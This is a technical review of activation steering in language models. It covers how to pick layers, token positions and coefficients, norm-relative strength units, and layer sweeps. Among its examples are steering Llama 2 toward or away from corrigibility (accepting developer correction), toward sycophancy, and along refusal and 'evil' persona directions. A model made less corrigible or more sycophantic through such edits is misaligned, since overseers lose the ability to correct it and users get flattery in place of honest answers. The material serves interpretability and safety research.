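# Choosing the layer, token position and strength when steering language models

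## What activation steering adds, and the three settings it needs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the values the model computes internally as it runs. The model's weights, the parameters set during training, don't change, so the original behaviour returns once the vector is removed. Researchers have used the method to make models more truthful, reduce toxic text, make a chatbot agree with its user more or less often, and steer unrelated conversations towards weddings.

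Steering requires choosing the layer or layers and the tokens at which to add the vector, and how strongly to add it. A vector that works well with one combination of settings can have no visible effect with another, or can make the output incoherent. A failed attempt may therefore be due to the settings rather than the vector.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector for each token. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. The value of one token's residual stream at one layer is called an activation, written h. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in some of the earliest steering experiments, each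 activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer has two parts. One, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. The other, attention, moves information between tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention step as a sum, which in the notation used here is

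h_new = h + Σₖ Qₖ Attₖ(Pₖ h)

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, small units that run in parallel. Head k projects the activation into a smaller space (Pₖ), gathers information from other tokens there by taking a weighted average (Attₖ), and projects the result back up (Qₖ) before adding it to the stream. The head computes new weights for each text.

A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so a change made at one token can affect every later token but no earlier one. This is also why researchers often record activations at the last token of a text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does so on the grounds that attention has by then brought information from all the previous context to that position. In a chat, the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer, is called the prompt boundary.

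### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer in both runs, and subtracted one set from the other. They call the method activation addition. The two words differ in more ways than the intended one, and a vector made from a single pair includes all of those differences.

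*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023; often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, one question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer A consents and answer B doesn't. The researchers ran the model on the question followed by "A" and again followed by "B", recorded the activation at the answer letter each time, and took the difference. They repeated this for 290 questions and averaged the results. The subtraction cancels everything the two texts share, and averaging cancels the difference between the letters themselves, provided the corrigible answer is sometimes A and sometimes B.

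The result is a difference-of-means vector:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation on examples with the behaviour and μ₋ the mean on examples without it. The negative examples can show the opposite behaviour, or they can be unrelated text. Making one such vector took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes on a single GPU.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a simple argument for taking the mean, stated as a theorem. Suppose we want a single fixed vector v that moves each negative activation h₋ as close as possible to its positive partner h₊. We then minimise the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = the average of h₊ − h₋, which is the difference of means. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations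 vary most. That direction has no such guarantee and can lie almost at right angles to the difference between the two groups.

Im and Li also compared the recipes on Llama 2 7B Chat. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the mean difference reached 90% accuracy, against 80% for a vector from a trained classifier and 64% for principal component analysis of the differences. The ranking held across most of their tasks, but some of the gap could well come from differences in strength. They searched the same multipliers, 0.5 to 3, for every method, even though the vectors had different lengths. The principal components had length one, while the classifier vectors had the length of one standard deviation along their direction. The theorem is also about matching activations, so researchers still have to measure whether the text changes as intended.

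### The addition rule

With the vector in hand, steering is one line of arithmetic. In the form that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give it:

h ← h + αv

A positive coefficient α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at α = 2 and declined to recommend the diet at α = −2. Turner and colleagues illustrate the addition with an imaginary model whose activations are single numbers. If the prompt token "I" has the value 20 on entering layer 6, and the wedding vector has the value 36 there, the model continues its computation with 56.

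Papers differ slightly in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it to the residual stream as it enters a layer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* adds it to the MLP's output just before that output is added to the stream. In Llama models, this is equivalent to adding the vector to the stream as it leaves the layer. The stream leaving one layer is the stream entering the next, so "layer 13" can mean either of two neighbouring places, depending on whose code one runs.

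Steering doesn't change anything the model computed before the activation was shifted. Later layers work on the shifted activation, and later tokens are affected when their attention heads attend to the steered token at those layers. Below the steered layer, steering affects a newly generated token only through its influence on which words the model has already written.

The rule adds the same αv whether or not the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because the coefficient alone then doesn't determine how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For example, a prompt that already provokes a refusal produces different activations from one that doesn't, but the rule adds the same vector to both.

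### Judging the result

Three outcomes matter when choosing the layer, the tokens and the coefficient: how strongly the behaviour appears, whether the text stays coherent, and whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

To measure the behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the matching answer on 50 held-out questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, steering at layer 13 raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. The sycophancy score started at 0.63 and fell in both cases, to 0.60 when they added the vector and 0.56 when they subtracted it. They also had GPT-4 score open-ended answers, which is closer to what most people want from steering but introduces GPT-4's scoring errors.

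Coherence is harder to measure. One common proxy is the probability that another language model assigns to the text, which should be low if the text is garbled. Turner and colleagues used this proxy when steering Llama-3-8B to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Success rose from 42% to 67%, but their disfluency score also rose, from 6.1 to 15.2 (lower is better). Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a positive continuation of a negative review is improbable even when it is well written. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 and human readers to judge the text. They found that it got worse at larger multipliers, so they limited the range they used.

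To test capability, they ran Llama 2 13B Chat on a sample of MLMU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, reduced to two options per question. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With steering, this was between 0.57 and 0.65 depending on the vector and its sign, and they concluded that steering has no significant effect. But guessing scores 0.5 with two options, so the largest fall, from 0.63 to 0.57, removes almost half of the model's margin over chance. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which reduces sycophancy by reusing vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, leaves open the effect on general capability beyond a small set of factual probes.

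### Settings in early and influential work

The work from 2023 and 2024 in the table below is dated, and its models are far weaker than current ones. But later researchers adopted its conventions, including some that are incompatible with each other.

Two of the rows depart from plain addition to the residual stream. Li and colleagues intervene inside attention, on the outputs of the 48 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active "features", each with its own direction. The researchers clamped a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, which means they held it at a chosen value whatever the text. If the feature's value is f and the target is F, clamping adds (F − f) times the feature's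 direction to the activation, so the change is smaller when the concept is already present. Where the feature is inactive (f = 0), clamping adds a fixed vector. At the strongest setting they show, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic also let the public talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of the model with this feature turned up, for 24 hours.

The last row covers persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for character traits. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, along with an automated way to write the contrasting prompts. The settings come from a 2026 follow-up, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which chose each trait's layer and coefficient to keep the text coherent.

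| Work | Model | Where the change goes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Stream entering one layer, starting at the first prompt token: layer 6 for praise, 20 for anger, 23 for a conspiracy theory | Coefficient 15 for praise, 10 for anger, 1 for the conspiracy theory |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 48 attention heads, at each next-token prediction | 15 standard deviations along each head's "truthful" direction |
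| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat | Every token after the prompt; best layer 13 in the 7B model, usually 14 or 15 in the 13B | Multipliers of ±1 on multiple-choice tests, ±2 in sample free text |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream at the middle layer | Feature clamped to 10 times its maximum activation |
| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | OLMo-3-7B | Layer 16 for evil, sycophantic and impolite; layer 20 for humorous | Coefficient 0.5 at layer 16, 0.3 at layer 20 |

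The numbers in the last column aren't comparable. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between the activations of two short prompts by 15, whereas Li and colleagues shift activations inside an attention head by 15 standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.5 could be a larger push than either, depending on the length of the vector it multiplies and the size of the activation that vector is added to.

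### Why the settings interact

Even with one model and one behaviour, a coefficient has no fixed meaning until the tokens and the layer are settled.

The number of steered tokens affects how strongly steering acts on later ones. An attention head at a later token forms a weighted average of what it reads from earlier tokens. If each steered token carries an extra αv and the attention weights stay roughly the same, the head's output shifts in proportion to α times the share of attention on steered tokens. If a single steered token gets 2% of a head's attention, steering every token the head can read would shift its output about fifty times as much at the same α. This is only a rough guide, because the added vector also changes the attention weights and layers rescale their inputs. Still, it fits a suggestion by Panickssery and colleagues that adding the vector at every token after the prompt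 limits how strong the steering can be before the text degrades, and that a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens might allow a better trade-off.

The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the layer. A difference-of-means vector is computed from one layer's activations, so changing the layer usually means using a new vector with a different length. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so a vector that is large relative to the activations at an early layer may be small relative to those at a late one. Steering at a later layer also leaves fewer layers to process the change.

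This makes it risky to tune one setting at a time. Panickssery and colleagues scaled their vectors to a common size across behaviours but not across layers. They then compared all layers at a multiplier of 1, and tried other multipliers only at the layer that did best. They acknowledge that this could have skewed the choice of layer. For example, a layer that worked best at a multiplier of 3 could have been ruled out at 1 and never tested at 3.

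## Measuring strength against the size of the activations

To compare edits across layers, models and vectors, we can divide the length of the added vector, |α|‖v‖, by the length, or norm, of the activation that receives it. The result is the relative strength:

c = |α|‖v‖ / ‖h‖

An added vector of length 10 has c = 0.29 if the activation's norm is 35, but only 0.006 if the norm is 1,577. Both norms are averages from widely used open models.

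### Why the ratio matters

In most current transformers, each attention or MLP part starts by rescaling the activation to a standard length. The most common version, RMSNorm, computes

RMSNorm(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ g

where d is the number of coordinates, g is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If we double both the activation and the added vector, the factor of two cancels and the next part of the model reads the same input as before. If we double only the added vector, the input changes. So what the next part reads depends on the two directions and on c, but not on α separately.

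The model then adds the output of that part to the original activation, which still has its full length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that, as a result, the same update can greatly change the direction of a short activation but barely change that of a long one. A steering vector is also added to the activation, so its effect depends on the activation's length in the same way.

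### Norms grow with depth and differ between models

Activations lengthen with depth more in some models than in others. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes such growth as well known in "pre-norm" transformers, which rescale the input to each part as above. It also lists designs that limit the growth, for example by rescaling each part's output before adding it to the stream. A depth correction that works in one model may therefore be wrong in another.

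The activation norm can grow abruptly between layers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features made the text incoherent at layer 24, which the paper attributes to the same coefficients producing 2.5 times as much force. But the paper defines a coefficient's force as scaling with the norm, so the edit would be the same fraction of the activation at both layers. If so, equal relative strengths gave very different results, and something other than the larger force must explain the failure. One possible cause is that layer 24, at a relative depth of 0.92, leaves the model almost no layers in which to process the change.

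Activation size varies even more between models than between layers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the mean activation norm over prompt tokens in three models and chose their range of coefficients to match. The last column shows the largest coefficient in their main range divided by the mean norm.

| Model | Layer | Mean norm | Largest coefficient | c |
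|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 20 | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

The coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but the relative strengths only by about 2.

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap, with coefficients of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. A likely reason is that Gemma's activations are 22 times as long as Llama's in the table above. The paper instead attributes most of the gap to the two autoencoders, whose vectors have different lengths. Those lengths can't explain the gap if the experiments followed the paper's formula, which divides each vector by its length before adding it.

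Raw coefficients can also produce spurious findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using raw difference vectors and one fixed coefficient. The effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the length of the raw vector varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. When they instead set the strength as a fraction of the norm and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

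The metric was a problem as well as the units. Even with raw coefficients, Wu and colleagues found no significant trend once they measured how much steering favoured the target over a control, such as Paris over Tokyo, instead of the target's probability alone.

### What a given relative strength does to an activation

Suppose the steering vector is orthogonal (at right angles) to the activation. By Pythagoras,

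‖h + αv‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + c²)

and the activation turns by an angle of arctan c. With c = 0.5 it becomes √1.25 ≈ 1.12 times as long, an increase of 12%, and turns by 27 degrees. With c = 1 it becomes 41% longer and turns by 45 degrees. With c = 0.1 it turns by 6 degrees but lengthens by only half a percent, so weak steering is almost a pure rotation.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Steering vectors aren't random, but we can test whether they are also nearly orthogonal to the activations. A vector that points partly along the activation would lengthen it more when added than when subtracted. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen model, adding a feature's direction with a coefficient of 1,000 made activations 1.58 times as long on average, and subtracting it made them 1.57 times as long, so orthogonality is a good approximation there.

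When it isn't, let a be the cosine of the angle between the activation and the added vector αv, so that a is positive when the two point in similar directions. The general formulas are

‖h + αv‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2ac + c²)

cos(angle turned) = (1 + ac) / √(1 + 2ac + c²)

With c = 0.5 and a = 0.3, the activation becomes about 24% longer and turns by 23 degrees. With a = −0.3 it becomes 3% shorter and turns by 29 degrees. The same vector and coefficient can therefore have somewhat different effects on two tokens, even if their activations are equally long.

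The length of the total edit also needs checking when several vectors are combined. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three unit vectors with a shared coefficient in Qwen. The sum of the vectors had length 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 produced an edit of length 955. In Llama, subtracting three features with a coefficient of 10 made 21% of answers to unrelated requests degenerate (very short or stuck in a loop), compared with none when they subtracted a single feature with the same coefficient. When they gave the single feature the same total length, 17.9, the rate rose to 12.5%, so much of the apparent effect of combining features came from the size of the edit. The remaining difference could easily be chance, since each condition had 24 answers.

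Relative strength measures only the size of an edit, though, and two edits with equal c can do very different amounts of damage depending on their directions. Subtracting random vectors of length 17.9 from the same Llama activations produced no degenerate answers in 120 attempts.

### Four units and how to convert between them

Researchers measure steering strength in four main units. In the table, v is a difference-of-means vector, v̂ = v/‖v‖ is that vector rescaled to length one, n is the mean activation norm at the steered layer, and k is the number v is multiplied by.

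| Unit | Rule for a positive push | Relative strength at one token | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient on a unit vector | h + αv̂ | α/‖h‖ | Comparing layers or models |
| Multiple of the difference of means | h + kv | k‖v‖/‖h‖ | Comparing vectors of different lengths |
| Fraction of the layer's mean norm | h + c·n·v̂ | c·n/‖h‖ | When a few tokens distort the mean, or norms vary widely |
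| Fraction of each token's own norm | h + c‖h‖v̂ | c | When some tokens have extreme norms, or the fraction is large compared with natural differences |

Setting the lengths of the edits equal converts between the three measures of strength: α = k‖v‖ = c·n. If the vector has length 50 and the mean norm is 350, then k = 1, α = 50 and c ≈ 0.14 all describe the same edit.

Raw coefficients are fine for comparing strengths of the same unit vector at the same layer. But readers can't interpret them without knowing the activation norm n at that layer, so a paper that reports α should also report n.

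**Multiples of the difference of means** have a natural scale, because adding v = μ₊ − μ₋ once (k = 1) moves the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. However, the length of v depends on the examples. Unintended differences between the positive and negative texts, such as topic or format, can make v longer, so that k = 1 becomes a larger push. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) deals with unequal lengths by rescaling all the vectors at a layer to their mean length, and also reports the strength relative to the typical activation norm.

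Wu and colleagues expressed steering strength as a fraction of the layer's mean activation norm, n, in their corrected comparison. Every token still receives the same vector, so the code is no more complicated than for a raw coefficient, but this method requires first running the unsteered model on a sample of text to measure n.

Setting the strength as a **fraction of each token's own norm** requires no such measurement. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) multiply the unit vector by c‖h‖ separately for each token, trying values of c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They use this rule for all four methods in their comparison that add a vector, which avoids the unequal vector lengths in Im and Li's comparison.

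### Which tokens to average over

The mean norm can change by about a factor of two depending on which tokens it includes. The Qwen figure of 1,577 is an average over all prompt tokens, including those of the chat template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average of only about 840 on generated tokens.

For the edit of length 1,000, the prompt average gives c = 1,000/1,577 = 0.63, and the formula predicts that activations become √(1 + 0.63²) = 1.18 times as long. The generated-token average gives c = 1.19 and a predicted ratio of 1.55. The measured ratio was 1.57.

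Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the discrepancy to the shorter activations of generated tokens. But they state that they averaged the measured ratio over prompt tokens alone, so generated tokens can't have affected it. More likely, a few extremely long activations inflated the prompt average.

Such activations are common at the start of a text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they arise because the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it whatever text follows, and pushes it towards a direction that triggers very large values in the middle layers. Full stops and newlines sometimes behave the same way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these values can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) recorded a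 single coordinate of 17,536 at the first token in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters.

One such token is enough to explain the Qwen figures. In an invented prompt of 20 tokens, the first activation has norm 16,340 and the other 19 have norm 800, so the mean is 1,577. An orthogonal edit of length 1,000 makes the 19 ordinary activations 1.60 times as long and leaves the first almost unchanged, so the average ratio is 1.57. Edits of length 500 and 1,500 give average ratios of 1.17 and 2.07, which match what Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured when they subtracted the feature. The match doesn't prove that their prompts looked like this, but it suggests that the prompt average is a poor guide to the norm of a typical token's activation.

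*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured the spread of activation norms in seven models, at a relative depth of 0.75. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean for four of them.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
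| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |

For the Llama and Qwen chat models, a single mean norm describes generated tokens well but the whole prompt very badly. Gemma's norms are less regular even at the last prompt token, where the spread ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is due to Gemma's architecture, which also normalises the output of each part. However, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models from four families, including Gemma. The result may depend on which texts and tokens researchers sample.

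The safest course is to measure norms on the tokens that will receive the vector, leave out the first few tokens of the prompt, and use the median. Scaling to each token's own norm avoids the averaging problem, but tokens with very large norms then receive very large edits. With c = 0.5, the first token of the imaginary prompt would receive an edit of length 8,170, while the others would receive edits of length 400. Anyone who uses that unit on the prompt should consider leaving the first token unsteered.

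### When a small fraction of the norm is a large change

Even an accurately measured activation norm can be the wrong reference for setting steering strength. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, while it rated the safety of buildings photographed after earthquakes. Without steering, the model flagged only 27% of the unsafe buildings. For each of layers 22, 23 and 24 of the model's 28, Zhou made a fear vector by subtracting the mean activation on neutral scenes from the mean on frightening ones.

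The activations at these layers had mean norms of about 244 to 391, while the vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. Adding the vector once therefore gives c of about 0.15. An edit as long as the activation, c = 1, would have been about seven times as large as the average difference between a frightening scene and a neutral one. Zhou expected such an edit to produce degenerate text and so measured strength in multiples of the vector.

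A multiple of 0.5 at each of the three layers (c of roughly 0.07 per layer) raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged to 76%. This happened because the model flagged buildings more readily in general; it did not get better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. A multiple of 1 was already too strong in validation tests on emotional images. The model's accuracy in naming the emotion, averaged over four classes, fell from 0.61 to 0.34, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

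The choice of unit matters in practice because people search over round numbers, even though either unit can express any of these edits. A search over c in steps of 0.1, like that of Xenos and colleagues, would have skipped the setting that worked for Zhou. The comparison is rough because Xenos and colleagues steered one layer and Zhou steered three.

Activations are much longer than the differences between them, perhaps partly because a few very large coordinates make up much of their length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that these coordinates stay roughly constant across inputs, so they add to the norm but hardly distinguish one text from another. Suppose an activation of norm 350 consists of a constant part of length 300 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 180 that varies with the text. An edit with c = 0.5 has length 175, which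 is half the length of the whole activation but almost the full length of the part that varies.

Both c and k are therefore worth recording, because c allows comparison between layers and models, and k shows how far the edit goes beyond the contrast in the data.

### Whether to restore the length after adding the vector

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Some methods instead rotate the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length fixed. Their designers argue that the direction represents the concept and that an unusual length may make the generated text worse. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both claims.

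They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict truthfulness, toxicity, and sentiment in two sets of reviews from the model's activations. One probe used the raw activation h, another used h/‖h‖, which keeps only the direction, and a third used only the norm ‖h‖. On one of the sentiment sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Across all seven models and four datasets, the accuracies of the first two never differed by more than a percentage point, and that of the norm-only probe stayed between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This is good evidence that direction carries these concepts, although a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

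To test the effect of length, the researchers fixed the direction and varied only the norm. They turned each activation until its cosine with the steering vector reached a target γ. Plain addition can reach the same direction with a separate coefficient for each token. If a is now the cosine between h and v̂ before steering, the required coefficient on the unit vector is

α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − a²)/√(1 − γ²) − a)

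For an activation that starts orthogonal to the vector, a = 0 and this reduces to c = γ/√(1 − γ²). After the rotation, they multiplied the activation by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, then measured the change in the target behaviour and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The table gives it as a ratio to the unsteered model's perplexity, so 1 means no change. The table compares activations kept at their original length with activations made 20% longer.

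| Target γ | Equivalent c if orthogonal | Perplexity ratio, same length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Behaviour change, same length | Behaviour change, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 points | +0.84 points |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At the highest strength, the longer activation had lower perplexity in all 70 comparisons, so keeping the original length isn't always the safest choice. But perplexity was still 84 times that of the unsteered model, and the behaviour improved less than it did at γ = 0.3, so there is no good reason to use this setting. At γ = 0.3, steering achieves most of its benefit with a much smaller increase in perplexity, and the extra length makes almost no difference on average. The 70-billion-parameter model is a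 partial exception, as the longer activation reduced its perplexity from 1.96 to 1.78 times that of the unsteered model.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information alongside the steered concept. Another possible explanation is normalisation. The next part of the model rescales its input, so lengthening the activation doesn't change that part's output. Adding this output back then changes the direction of a longer activation less. If strong steering makes the outputs of later layers unreliable, a longer activation would reduce their effect. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

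The researchers also added the vector with one fixed coefficient for all tokens, then restored each activation's original length. Restoring the length hardly changed the behaviour or the perplexity at any strength they tried. Turning every token by a fixed angle raised perplexity much more at high strengths, though it also preserved length. The first token may be part of the reason. A fixed coefficient hardly turns its extremely long activation, while a fixed angle turns it as far as any other. All these tests used a single layer in each model, so the best length could differ at other layers. At c = 0.3, however, adding an orthogonal vector lengthens the activation by only 4%, so restoring the original length makes little difference to the activation.

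## Why middle layers usually work best

Researchers who steer one layer at a time usually find that steering has the most effect in the middle layers and little effect near the input or output. "Middle" is a loose term here, since the peaks in the sweeps below lie at relative depths from 0.36 to 0.74.

### The layer sweeps

Panickssery and colleagues ran the best-known early layer sweep in 2023. They tested seven behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models using their multiple-choice questions, and the steering effect peaked at similar layers for all seven. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* repeated the sweep for refusal alone and added the 70-billion-parameter model.

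More recent sweeps score free text. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Chen and colleagues' persona-vector method to make vectors for ten personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The unsteered model averaged 49.4. Adding the vector at one layer at a time raised the average to 50.5 at layer 5, 53.0 at layer 10, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. Layer 20 was best for eight traits, and the other two (dependable and calm) already scored above 90 without steering.

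The top of the curve is fairly broad. In a separate experiment with the "outgoing" vector, Feng and colleagues got scores between 80 and 85 at every layer from 18 to 22, compared with 66 at layer 15 and 64 at layer 25.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested steering towards emotions at every layer of three "omni-modal" models, which accept text, audio and images. They used a separate classifier to measure how much more of the target emotion appeared in the generated text.

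| Sweep | Model | Layers | What the researchers measured | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | Seven behaviours, multiple choice | 13 | 0.42 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | Seven behaviours, multiple choice | 14 or 15 | 0.36–0.38 |
| *Scaling laws for activation steering* | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | Refusal, multiple choice | – | About 0.4 |
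| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 (five tested) | Ten traits, free text | 20 | 0.74 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | Emotion, free text | 20 | 0.74 |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | Emotion, free text | 15 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | Emotion, free text | 19 | 0.54 |

The multiple-choice sweeps peak at a relative depth of about 0.4, and the two Qwen sweeps, which use free text, peak at 0.74. The model families may differ, but the type of test could matter too. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to turn an inclination to refuse into the letter A or B, and it may do this well before the last layer. None of these sweeps used both kinds of test on the same model, so we can't separate the two explanations. The peak at 0.48 in Phi-4 does show that free text doesn't always favour later layers.

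### Early layers may not yet contain the direction

At the input, a token's activation depends only on the token itself. Suppose a steering vector is made from activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, and the matching answer is A half the time and B half the time. The positive and negative examples then have the same mean activation at the input, so v = μ₊ − μ₋ = 0. The vector can be nonzero only after attention has brought information about the question to the answer letter.

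Vectors averaged over whole responses, like those of Feng and colleagues, are nonzero at the input, but there they only reflect which words are more common in one set of responses than in the other.

The abstract direction seems to appear over just a few layers. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat on refusal questions. At layer 9 the points separated only by answer letter, but at layer 10 they also separated by whether the answer was a refusal. This second separation also appeared about a third of the way through the model for the other behaviours. The direction then becomes more stable, with vectors from different layers resembling each other more in the second half of the model than in the first.

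*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares a model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and splits the difference into each layer's contribution. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen for steering was either the last one with a large contribution or the one straight after it. So the best layer for steering seems to be about where a prompted model finishes adding the trait.

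The match is less impressive than it sounds. Three of the nine combinations appear to come from Llama-3.2-3B, which Chen and colleagues didn't test and for which Heyman and Vandeputte chose layer 16 themselves. The match is also only a correlation, as is the broader evidence that middle layers carry more general information. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that activations from intermediate layers often match human brain activity best. That fits the idea that these layers represent meaning, but it isn't direct evidence about steering.

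Two experiments provide causal evidence. In the first, Panickssery and colleagues took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers, and it worked even better at some earlier layers than at layer 13. This suggests that early layers can pass on a good direction, and that the problem with steering there is that the vectors computed from their own activations are poor. However, activations have smaller norms at earlier layers, so the same vector was also a larger relative push, which confounds the comparison.

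In the second experiment, *Steering at the Source* (2026) made a separate vector from the output of each attention and MLP component. Steering with these vectors substantially amplified a persona only at particular attention layers: layer 20 in a Qwen model (19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in a Llama model. The persona direction in the residual stream also changed abruptly at one layer, then stayed stable through the final layer.

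Neighbouring layers have almost the same number of layers after them, so a sharp difference in how well steering works at each must come mostly from the vectors. This supports the view that particular layers write the trait into the residual stream. However, the experiment used a coefficient of 2.5 throughout. Parts of the model that contribute little of the trait may have produced short vectors, which might have worked with a larger coefficient.

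### A late vector has few layers left to act on it

After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation with a stored vector for that token. A steering vector added at this point changes each token's score by a fixed amount, apart from an overall rescaling. It can make "wonderful" more likely, but it can affect how the model interprets the question or decides what to write about only through the words the model has already produced. A vector added at an earlier layer can also affect these processes directly.

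Some researchers already choose layers on this basis. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 so that half the network comes after the edit, but doesn't test whether this matters.

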